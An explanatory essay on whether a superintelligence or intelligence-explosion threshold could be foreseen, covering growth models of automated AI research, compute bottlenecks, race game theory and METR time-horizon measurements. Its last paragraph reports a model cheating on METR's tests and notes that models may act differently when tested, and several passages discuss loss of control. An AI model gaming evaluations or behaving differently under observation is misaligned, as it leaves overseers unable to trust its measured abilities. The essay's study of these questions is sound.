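# Could a superintelligence threshold be recognised in advance, and how does expecting one change the race?

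## What the threshold is and what recognising it in advance would mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, have both predicted one in the coming years, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Some of those who expect superintelligence think AI would improve at roughly its familiar pace until AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems, and much faster after that. Whoever owned the leading system at that point might pull away from everyone else.

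Could a company or government tell that a superintelligence threshold was near before anyone crossed it? And what do rival states and laboratories have reason to do if one of them expects itself or a rival to cross it first? Both answers depend on what "the threshold" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### Good's argument

The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage up to its best-known line, that such a machine is the last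 invention people need ever make. Good's sentence continues, in the version quoted in Wilks's lecture slides (2019), with the proviso that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned the passage into a formal argument. He argues that someone will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step. The argument assumes that intelligence is one thing that can be compared between systems, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny this. It also assumes that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning a disaster, a lack of desire to go on, or active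 prevention. Active prevention matters for any race because it includes sabotage by a rival.

The argument is weak on speed. Chalmers allows decades for the step to superintelligence, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. A machine that can design a better machine might take a long time to do it, or the improvement might be small and the next one smaller. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for chains in which each system builds the next, but capabilities may explode, progress may run at some multiple of its old speed, or the gains may fizzle out. Good's premises are consistent with all three outcomes, so his "unquestionably" is too strong.

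Present-day versions of the argument do not need a machine that beats humans at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that begins when a company has AI systems that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code and running experiments. The company can run many copies at once, so its effective research workforce grows. The larger workforce finds better training methods and more efficient code. The company builds these into its next system, which does research better or costs less to run, and the workforce grows again. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

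Older technologies had loops like this too. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example. Chan and colleagues see AI as different because of how much it would contribute to designing its own next generation. Software is also worth watching in particular because it can improve faster than hardware. A company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. In a software intelligence explosion, the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers.

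Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the loop. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. And some steps simply take time, such as a training run that lasts months. Growth models can help assess whether the loop is stronger than these frictions.

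### Four lines under one name

*Full automation of AI research* is the point at which AI systems do every task in AI research and development without human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from automatability, which means that AI could make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might reach automatability but keep its human researchers because regulation required it or because new ways of working spread slowly.

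*Self-sustaining acceleration* is the point at which AI systems can keep AI progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human staff and computing power. Good conflated this with automation, but Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, since diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent it. Acceleration can also happen while a fixed human staff remains involved, provided that each gain in AI ability speeds up the next by enough. It may be temporary, or confined to "narrow" abilities, so that systems rapidly get better at optimising AI research but improve much less at the work the wider economy pays for.

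The term "intelligence explosion" is closely related to this threshold, but writers define it differently. For Cunningham and colleagues, it means capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations. The glossary of an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), defines it as AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so in Cunningham and colleagues' terms it is the borderline case just short of acceleration. Chan and colleagues mean years of advances compressed into months or less. Their definition is the most useful for thinking about a race, because a rival who is some months behind needs to know how much can happen in those months. They note that a software-driven explosion in this sense requires self-sustaining acceleration. Such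 acceleration isn't enough on its own, because a loop can speed up very gradually.

*Superintelligence* itself is a level of ability, however and whenever a developer reaches it, so a system produced by decades of ordinary progress would qualify. This threshold is also blurred, because systems could become superhuman in mathematics or in computer attack and defence long before they were superhuman in general.

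*Decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Unlike the other thresholds, it is defined relative to competitors. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions under which the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability must be very rapid or discontinuous, because rivals could otherwise keep pace with their own projects. The system must also undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. Researchers disagree about how much the first mover would gain, and the conclusions of race models depend on the answer.

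An invented case shows how far apart the different thresholds can be. In its first year, laboratory A still has human researchers choosing which experiments to run, but its AI systems are good enough that each advance speeds up the next. The acceleration fades eight months later because experiments have to wait for chips. In the third year, A automates its last human research task, and progress continues at a steady rate. Laboratory B, in another country, does the same four months later. Both reach superintelligence in the sixth year, but neither gains a decisive advantage because each can defend itself against the other. Acceleration therefore comes before full automation, and superintelligence comes years after both. If instead A's systems became extraordinarily good at breaking into computer networks in the second year, and A's government used them to disable the military command of B's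 country, that would be a decisive advantage without superintelligence.

There may be no single point at which AI becomes superintelligent. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts AI overtaking humans gradually, one ability after another, with an explosion triggered at a discrete moment. If progress is closer to the gradual picture, a government that waits for such a moment will wait too long, and any moment it announces will be somewhat arbitrary.

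### Forecasting a crossing, noticing it, and seeing it afterwards

Recognising the threshold in advance means forecasting which line someone will cross, roughly when or under what conditions, and naming signs that others could check. This is harder than noticing the crossing while it happens, early enough to act, or identifying it afterwards from the record. A forecaster can miss a real crossing or raise an alarm over one that never comes, and a government that fears missing a crossing will have to accept more false alarms.

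Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the data they want companies to report. Some of it bears on how likely an explosion is: how tightly computing power, data and slow experiments limit progress, what additional research effort yields, and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Other data would help detect the onset, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithms become more efficient. They concede in a note that nobody has yet defined an explosion precisely, so two observers with the same figures could disagree about whether one had begun.

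Some thresholds would be easier to recognise than others. A company can watch for full automation fairly directly, by counting the research tasks its people still do. Self-sustaining acceleration is much harder to see, because the test is whether progress would speed up with staff and computing power held constant, and companies keep adding both. A run of unusually fast months could mean that acceleration has become self-sustaining, that the company bought more chips, or that progress has sped up only temporarily. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the extra inputs, and they may be able to tell only from later data. Developers can also be surprised by what a training run produces, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that "we could easily cross the threshold without realising."

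Decisive advantage is hard to recognise for a different reason. It depends on the rival's defences, which the leader cannot fully inspect, so a state might have such an advantage without knowing it, or wrongly believe it has one. Early recognition would give everyone time to prepare, but it could also prevent the leader from gaining the advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that if states can see early on that a project will end in a decisive advantage, they can use force or coercion to stop it first.

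### Who knows, and who knows that the others know

In a race, it matters who recognises the threshold. The developer knows the most, because it uses new systems internally before it sells them. Chan and colleagues warn that AI research could be substantially automated without outsiders being able to see it. Even so, a developer's knowledge has limits, as the trouble with acceleration shows. A rival knows what the developer publishes, what its own spies learn, and what it can infer from its own progress.

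Suppose that B's government steals an internal report showing that A's research is accelerating. Both sides now know this, but A does not know that B knows, so A sees no reason to reassure B, and B cannot raise the subject without exposing its spies. B can still respond by hurrying its own work or sabotaging A's, and A will not expect it. If A had published the report instead, the acceleration would be common knowledge, meaning that each side would know of it, know that the other knows, and so on without end. An agreement that "we both stop when this happens" needs something close to common knowledge. Each side must expect the other to see the sign, to read it in the same way, and to expect the same of its partner.

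### Expecting to cross first, or expecting the rival to

A side that expects to cross the threshold first has to choose whether to hurry, hide its work, or use part of its lead to be more careful. If it expects its rival to cross first, it may try to catch up, bargain, or interfere. Where progress is secret, both sides may believe they are ahead, or both may believe they are behind.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate how the second expectation affects a government. In their example, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build a superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of China building one at 5 per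 cent instead, it would hold back, even though its estimate of losing control of its own system was still 10 per cent.

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. It may still be bad for everyone.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, so a promise of restraint means little unless something changes the payoffs.

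In a *trust dilemma*, also known as a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one holding back. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and they illustrate it with these payoffs: mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, mutual racing is worth 1, and if only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a side that puts the chance of its rival also holding back above one in nine. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, that chance has to exceed one half. If mutual restraint is worth 10 but racing alone is worth 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even for a side that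 is certain its rival will hold back. Which game a side thinks it is in depends on what it expects to gain by crossing the threshold alone, and therefore on which threshold it believes in and how dangerous it thinks crossing would be.

All this supposes that both sides believe in a threshold. If only one does, their incentives differ. Katzke and Futerman observe that a state unaware of what superintelligence would mean has no motive to race for it, and they count a rival's ignorance among the few circumstances in which a state could race without a serious risk of war. The believer then has a reason to keep quiet. If it proposes mutual restraint instead, the other side may see only an attempt to hold back its industry. The belief can have these effects even if it is false. The situation is probably more dangerous when the sceptic is ahead. It releases what it regards as ordinary products,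 its rival sees them as signs that the threshold is near, and any sabotage that follows will look to the sceptic like an unprovoked attack.

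## What growth models say about a threshold and the signs before it

Whether AI progress speeds up depends largely on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to make up for easy ideas running out. Economists have studied the same two effects in technology as a whole for decades, and recent work on AI uses their equations. Most of the AI work assumes a fixed stock of computer chips.

### The condition on r

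In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, meaning how much useful research a given amount of computing power yields. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplication, because twice as many people working at once usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find as software improves.

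Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, which is δ × L^λ / A^β. If L stays the same, this rate falls as A rises, so a human team of fixed size improves the software by a smaller percentage each year. Jones attributed steady growth to a rising number of researchers.

If AI systems do all the research, labour in Ord's presentation becomes C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A makes the growth rate of software δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls, and if the two are equal, it stays constant and software grows exponentially.

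Analysts cannot measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate their ratio. When labour grows steadily, Jones's equation settles into a pattern in which β times the growth rate of software equals λ times the growth rate of labour. The ratio λ/β is therefore the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is called the returns to research, r, and it is above 1 when λ is larger than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, states the condition in terms of r. This form is useful because analysts can estimate r from the record of human researchers before anyone has automated the research.

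Forethought explains the condition with a toy model in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes one researcher two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the second doubling lasts 1.5 months, later ones keep getting shorter, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

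The algebra also gives the length of each doubling relative to the last. Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Without duplication, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, so the multiplier on doubling time is 2^(1/r−1). With duplication it is 2^(λ(1/r−1)), which is closer to 1 but on the same side of it. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last if λ is 1, and 0.94 times as long if λ is one half. Duplication makes both explosions and fizzles more gradual, and so harder to tell apart.

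(Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and Forethought's pass 1 together but otherwise differ: without duplication, 1.2 on Forethought's scale is about 1.17 on his.)

### Six-month doublings and noisy data

If the first doubling after full automation takes six months, with no duplication and no new chips, the next few doublings take the following numbers of months.

| r | Multiplier | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
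|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24.1 |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 43.7 |

If the equation is taken literally, the software level reaches infinity after 55 months at r = 1.2, after more than eleven years at r = 1.07, and never at r = 0.8. Yet growth in the early months is similar. After a year, software is 4.4 times its starting level at r = 1.2, 4.0 times at r = 1 and 3.6 times at r = 0.8.

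Suppose an observer can measure each doubling time with a standard error of 20 per cent, knows that staff and chips have not changed, and waits until the trend in doubling times is two standard errors from flat. The observer would then need about three doublings, or roughly a year and a half, to tell r = 1.2 from r = 0.8. Showing that progress at r = 1.2 is accelerating at all would take six doublings and 27 months, by which time software would be 64 times better. At r = 1.07 it would take ten doublings and about four years, and software would by then be a thousand times better.

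Assuming a 20 per cent error is optimistic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the available estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. One, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The standard error is about 30 per cent even for an average over eleven years, and the observer in the example has to measure every doubling separately.

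The first doubling might also be much shorter than six months. Forethought guesses that the extra labour from AI researchers could cut it to a month or two. With a one-month first doubling, the observer still needs six doublings at r = 1.2, but they take under five months. A faster explosion produces good enough evidence sooner, but software has improved just as much by then.

### What r might be

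Nobody has measured r for the work of a leading AI company. Forethought draws on estimates the research group Epoch made for narrower fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant of these, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4.

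Forethought then adjusts these figures, which mostly concern the efficiency of a basic algorithm. They leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and abilities that earlier systems lacked, which might raise it by a similar factor. Including both brings the best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing, and some of it may have depended on that growth. Forethought therefore lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to put r on either side of 1.

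The value of r can also change. There must be some physical limit to how much software can improve on a fixed set of chips, and r falls to zero as researchers approach it. So even if r is above 1 today, it might drop below 1 before AI systems can do all the research. Forethought infers that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early.

Progress could still be worryingly fast if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. A rival six months behind would have trouble telling this from an explosion, and the difference might not matter to it.

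### Two returns that must both exceed 1

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could do whatever a better system does.

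His model divides research into many tasks that cannot fully replace each other. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much they get done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. It also includes doing those tasks better.

If a company had 1,000 human researchers and AI systems could do half of its research tasks for free, people would still have to do the other half. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, his equations limit that company to the output of about 5,900 researchers. If AI systems could do almost every task, but the company's chips supplied only as much labour as 4,000 people, its output could never exceed that of 5,000. The company needs more capable systems in the first case and cheaper ones in the second, and an explosion requires continual progress on both capability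 and cost.

Each kind of progress has its own return. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour from the same chips doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff at the leading companies (about 2.4-fold a year). He estimates the capability return at 3.45 from the growth of time horizons and an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either return could be below 1.

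Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. In 56 per cent of them the efficiency return was above 1, and in 85 per cent the capability return was. In 49 per cent both were above 1, and these are the simulations that explode. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which held in 80 per cent of the simulations.

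Efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning its true rate would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

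Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates, and the disagreement among them matters more than the average. Three are similar, at 0.92, 0.99 and 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is one doubling a year. The fourth is 0.09. It comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help only at larger scale. If progress with fixed hardware resembles the fourth estimate, the efficiency return is about 0.1 and no explosion is expected. The same worry led Forethought to lower its guess for r.

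The efficiency return also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts researchers. If he also counted the computing power companies use for experiments, research input would have grown faster and the efficiency return would be 0.8. Two rows in the table of doubling times, one speeding up and the other slowing down, therefore correspond to two ways of counting the same history.

His model counts the computing power that runs the AI researchers but not the power needed to train new systems or run experiments, though he names experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This omission makes an explosion look easier than it may be. The model also treats AI systems with better research judgement than any human only as an efficiency gain on tasks that people can already do, which probably makes an explosion look harder than it may be.

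### Can labour replace experiments?

If AI researchers have ideas faster than a company's chips can test them, running more AI researchers will not help much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this using the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, careful thought can make up for missing experiments, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar r above 1. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, however many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

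They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and treated the number of experiments at close to full scale as the input. Leading models had grown enormously over the period, so each such experiment needed more and more computing power. With this change, the estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

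The two results give opposite answers from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-full-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value, when they calculated the price of computing power another way.

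Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. And AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch mistakes before an experiment starts or stop it once the result is clear.

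Whitfill and Wu answer the first two points with their second model. If efficiency gains go into making the leading model better, an experiment at its scale needs as much of the company's computing power as before. Being able to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of that size lets a company run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but if that ability stays fixed, the gain comes only once. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. An explosion therefore depends on whether important discoveries can keep coming from experiments that shrink relative to the best model of the day. Company accounts are poor evidence on this, and the randomised trials that Whitfill and Wu plan would be more convincing.

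### The time around the loop

In all the equations so far, an improvement starts helping with research as soon as someone makes it. In practice, a company has to train, test and install a better system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of one full cycle of improvement the *generation time*, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If every generation takes at least three months, a company completes at most four a year. Each can bring a large improvement, but finitely many finite improvements never add up to infinity. The curve therefore has no vertical asymptote, meaning a date by which it would pass every finite level. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord recalls an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers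 double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. If the generation time shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its first length, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, even if each system is vastly better than the one before.

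Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each new system multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last, the growth rate keeps rising even if every generation takes the same time. In the equations economists use for AI research, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord argues that a realistic loop normally produces faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote.

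In the worked example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months after about two and a half years. If a generation cannot take less than three months, the table is not reliable beyond that point. Growth could then keep accelerating only if each generation delivered more than one doubling.

Training time is the most obvious obstacle to a shorter loop. Forethought expects it to delay an explosion more than prevent one, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way, but thinks it very unlikely that they could fall arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches an explosion in which progress begins at its human pace, speeds up as AI systems shorten the loop, runs for a while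 at a fast but steady exponential rate, and levels off as it nears some limit.

The loss of the asymptote matters for recognition, even though nobody Ord knows of in the field expects infinite ability. Ord points out that an AI system could improve by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continue this pattern indefinitely without an asymptote, though an observer might conclude that one was coming. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so without strong assumptions about that course, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion in the strict sense. Ord still counts increasing returns as weak evidence for such an explosion.

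The choice of scale also makes a threshold harder to recognise, because progress that looks exponential on one reasonable measure of intelligence is a straight line on the logarithm of that measure. A developer could also cause great disruption without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress, at the old rate, every year.

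### How strong the feedback is now

The condition on r applies to a future in which AI systems do all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues study the present, when people still do much of it. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their rough calibration, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent. In their example, Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing its model Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

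For comparison, they take a claim that AI has made research four times as productive, which they think is very likely too high. Even that claim implies a gain of only 9 per cent per point, which compounds to a factor of four over about 16 points. A gain of 15 per cent per point would compound to a factor of more than nine. On these figures, feedback is helping AI research but is much too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

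The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on other rough estimates in the same calculation. The 9 per cent figure is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how much research productivity rises with AI ability, because studies of AI's usefulness to researchers do not report results in a form that fits their measure. For example, a study that finds programmers work 30 per cent faster with an AI system does not show how much faster they would work with a slightly better one. Cunningham and colleagues want these responses measured continually, which makes sense because the present answer could soon be out of date if a new system takes over the last few tasks holding up a project and raises productivity far more than the one before it.

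### What would be visible before the crossing

If human and AI labour add up, as Whitfill and Wu assume, Jones's equation gives a simple marker based on *s*, the share of total labour that AI supplies. With fixed chips and staff, a 1 per cent improvement in software increases total labour by *s* per cent. This raises the growth rate by λ × *s* per cent, while the increasing difficulty of research lowers it by β per cent. Progress therefore starts to accelerate when *s* exceeds β/λ, which is 1/r.

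If r is 4, the crossing happens when AI supplies a quarter of the research labour. If r is 2, it happens at one half. At Tadepalli's 1.07 it happens at 93 per cent, and below 1 it never happens. So if AI now supplies half of a laboratory's research labour, the crossing may already have happened, may still be far off, or may never come, depending on r. This share of effective research labour is different from the share of code that AI writes. Tadepalli would also reject adding human and AI labour together, since in his model they are not interchangeable across all tasks.

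Before the crossing, progress at a laboratory with fixed staff and chips would slow, reach a low point and then speed up. Real laboratories keep adding both, so analysts could find the low point only by using the same uncertain estimates that make r hard to measure.

Another sign, from Tadepalli's model, is the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. If that cost, after allowing for cheaper chips, falls faster than research input grows, the tighter of his two constraints is loosening. His central estimate is close enough to the threshold that a 6 per cent lower efficiency return would remove the explosion. An outsider could follow part of this trend from the prices of openly available models, but would need a company's own figures for its internal systems. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. A sharp fall in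 those times would matter whatever the value of r, because a rival would have less time to respond to each new system.

These models do contain a sharp threshold, but it is a value of r or of a similar quantity, not a date on which progress suddenly changes. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.96 months at r = 1.01 and 6.04 months at r = 0.99. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, so an explosion doesn't begin when the last task is automated either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI ability to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. In the first sense, it is already under way, whatever the value of r.

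Forethought therefore suggests that companies set their own limit. A company could commit not to build systems that would push software progress across the field beyond, say, five times its recent pace until it had specific protections in place, such as security against theft by foreign states and outside approval of major decisions. To judge how close the limit was, it would track software progress, test whether new systems can do AI research, and measure how much they help its own staff. Five is arbitrary, and progress could pass that pace without an explosion, or start more slowly and explode later. But a company can check the pace against its records and show the result to others, while the value of r remains disputed. Forethought warns that it may be too late to put such protections in place once clear signs of an explosion appear.

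## What measurements of current AI systems show

Nobody outside a leading laboratory can observe its returns to research, so public debate about a threshold relies mostly on test scores and whatever figures companies release. Tadepalli notes that the field has no agreed measure of the automation of AI research and that each developer reports different statistics. A measurement can give warning only if it changes before the threshold is reached and still works at that level of ability.

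### Time horizons

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its suite. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

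p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks and four-fifths of half-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes. If b is one half, the 80 per cent horizon is only seven and a half minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the model may finish a twelve-hour task in much less than twelve hours.

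Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR's early estimate was that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

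An observer would look for a steeper trend, but part of the steepening here comes from changes in the test. When METR moved to a larger suite of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The measured ratio between GPT-5 and GPT-4 therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although the models had not changed.

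The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models crossed most of this easier range in the period from GPT-4 to o1, so steady improvement then could have looked like a burst.

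METR's time-horizon estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot, but only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the same model was slightly above the trend at 50 per cent success, but on it or slightly below at 80 per cent. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as the suite runs out of hard tasks. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less.

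In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the tests. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The same test could therefore support opposite views on whether the trend had broken. Models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

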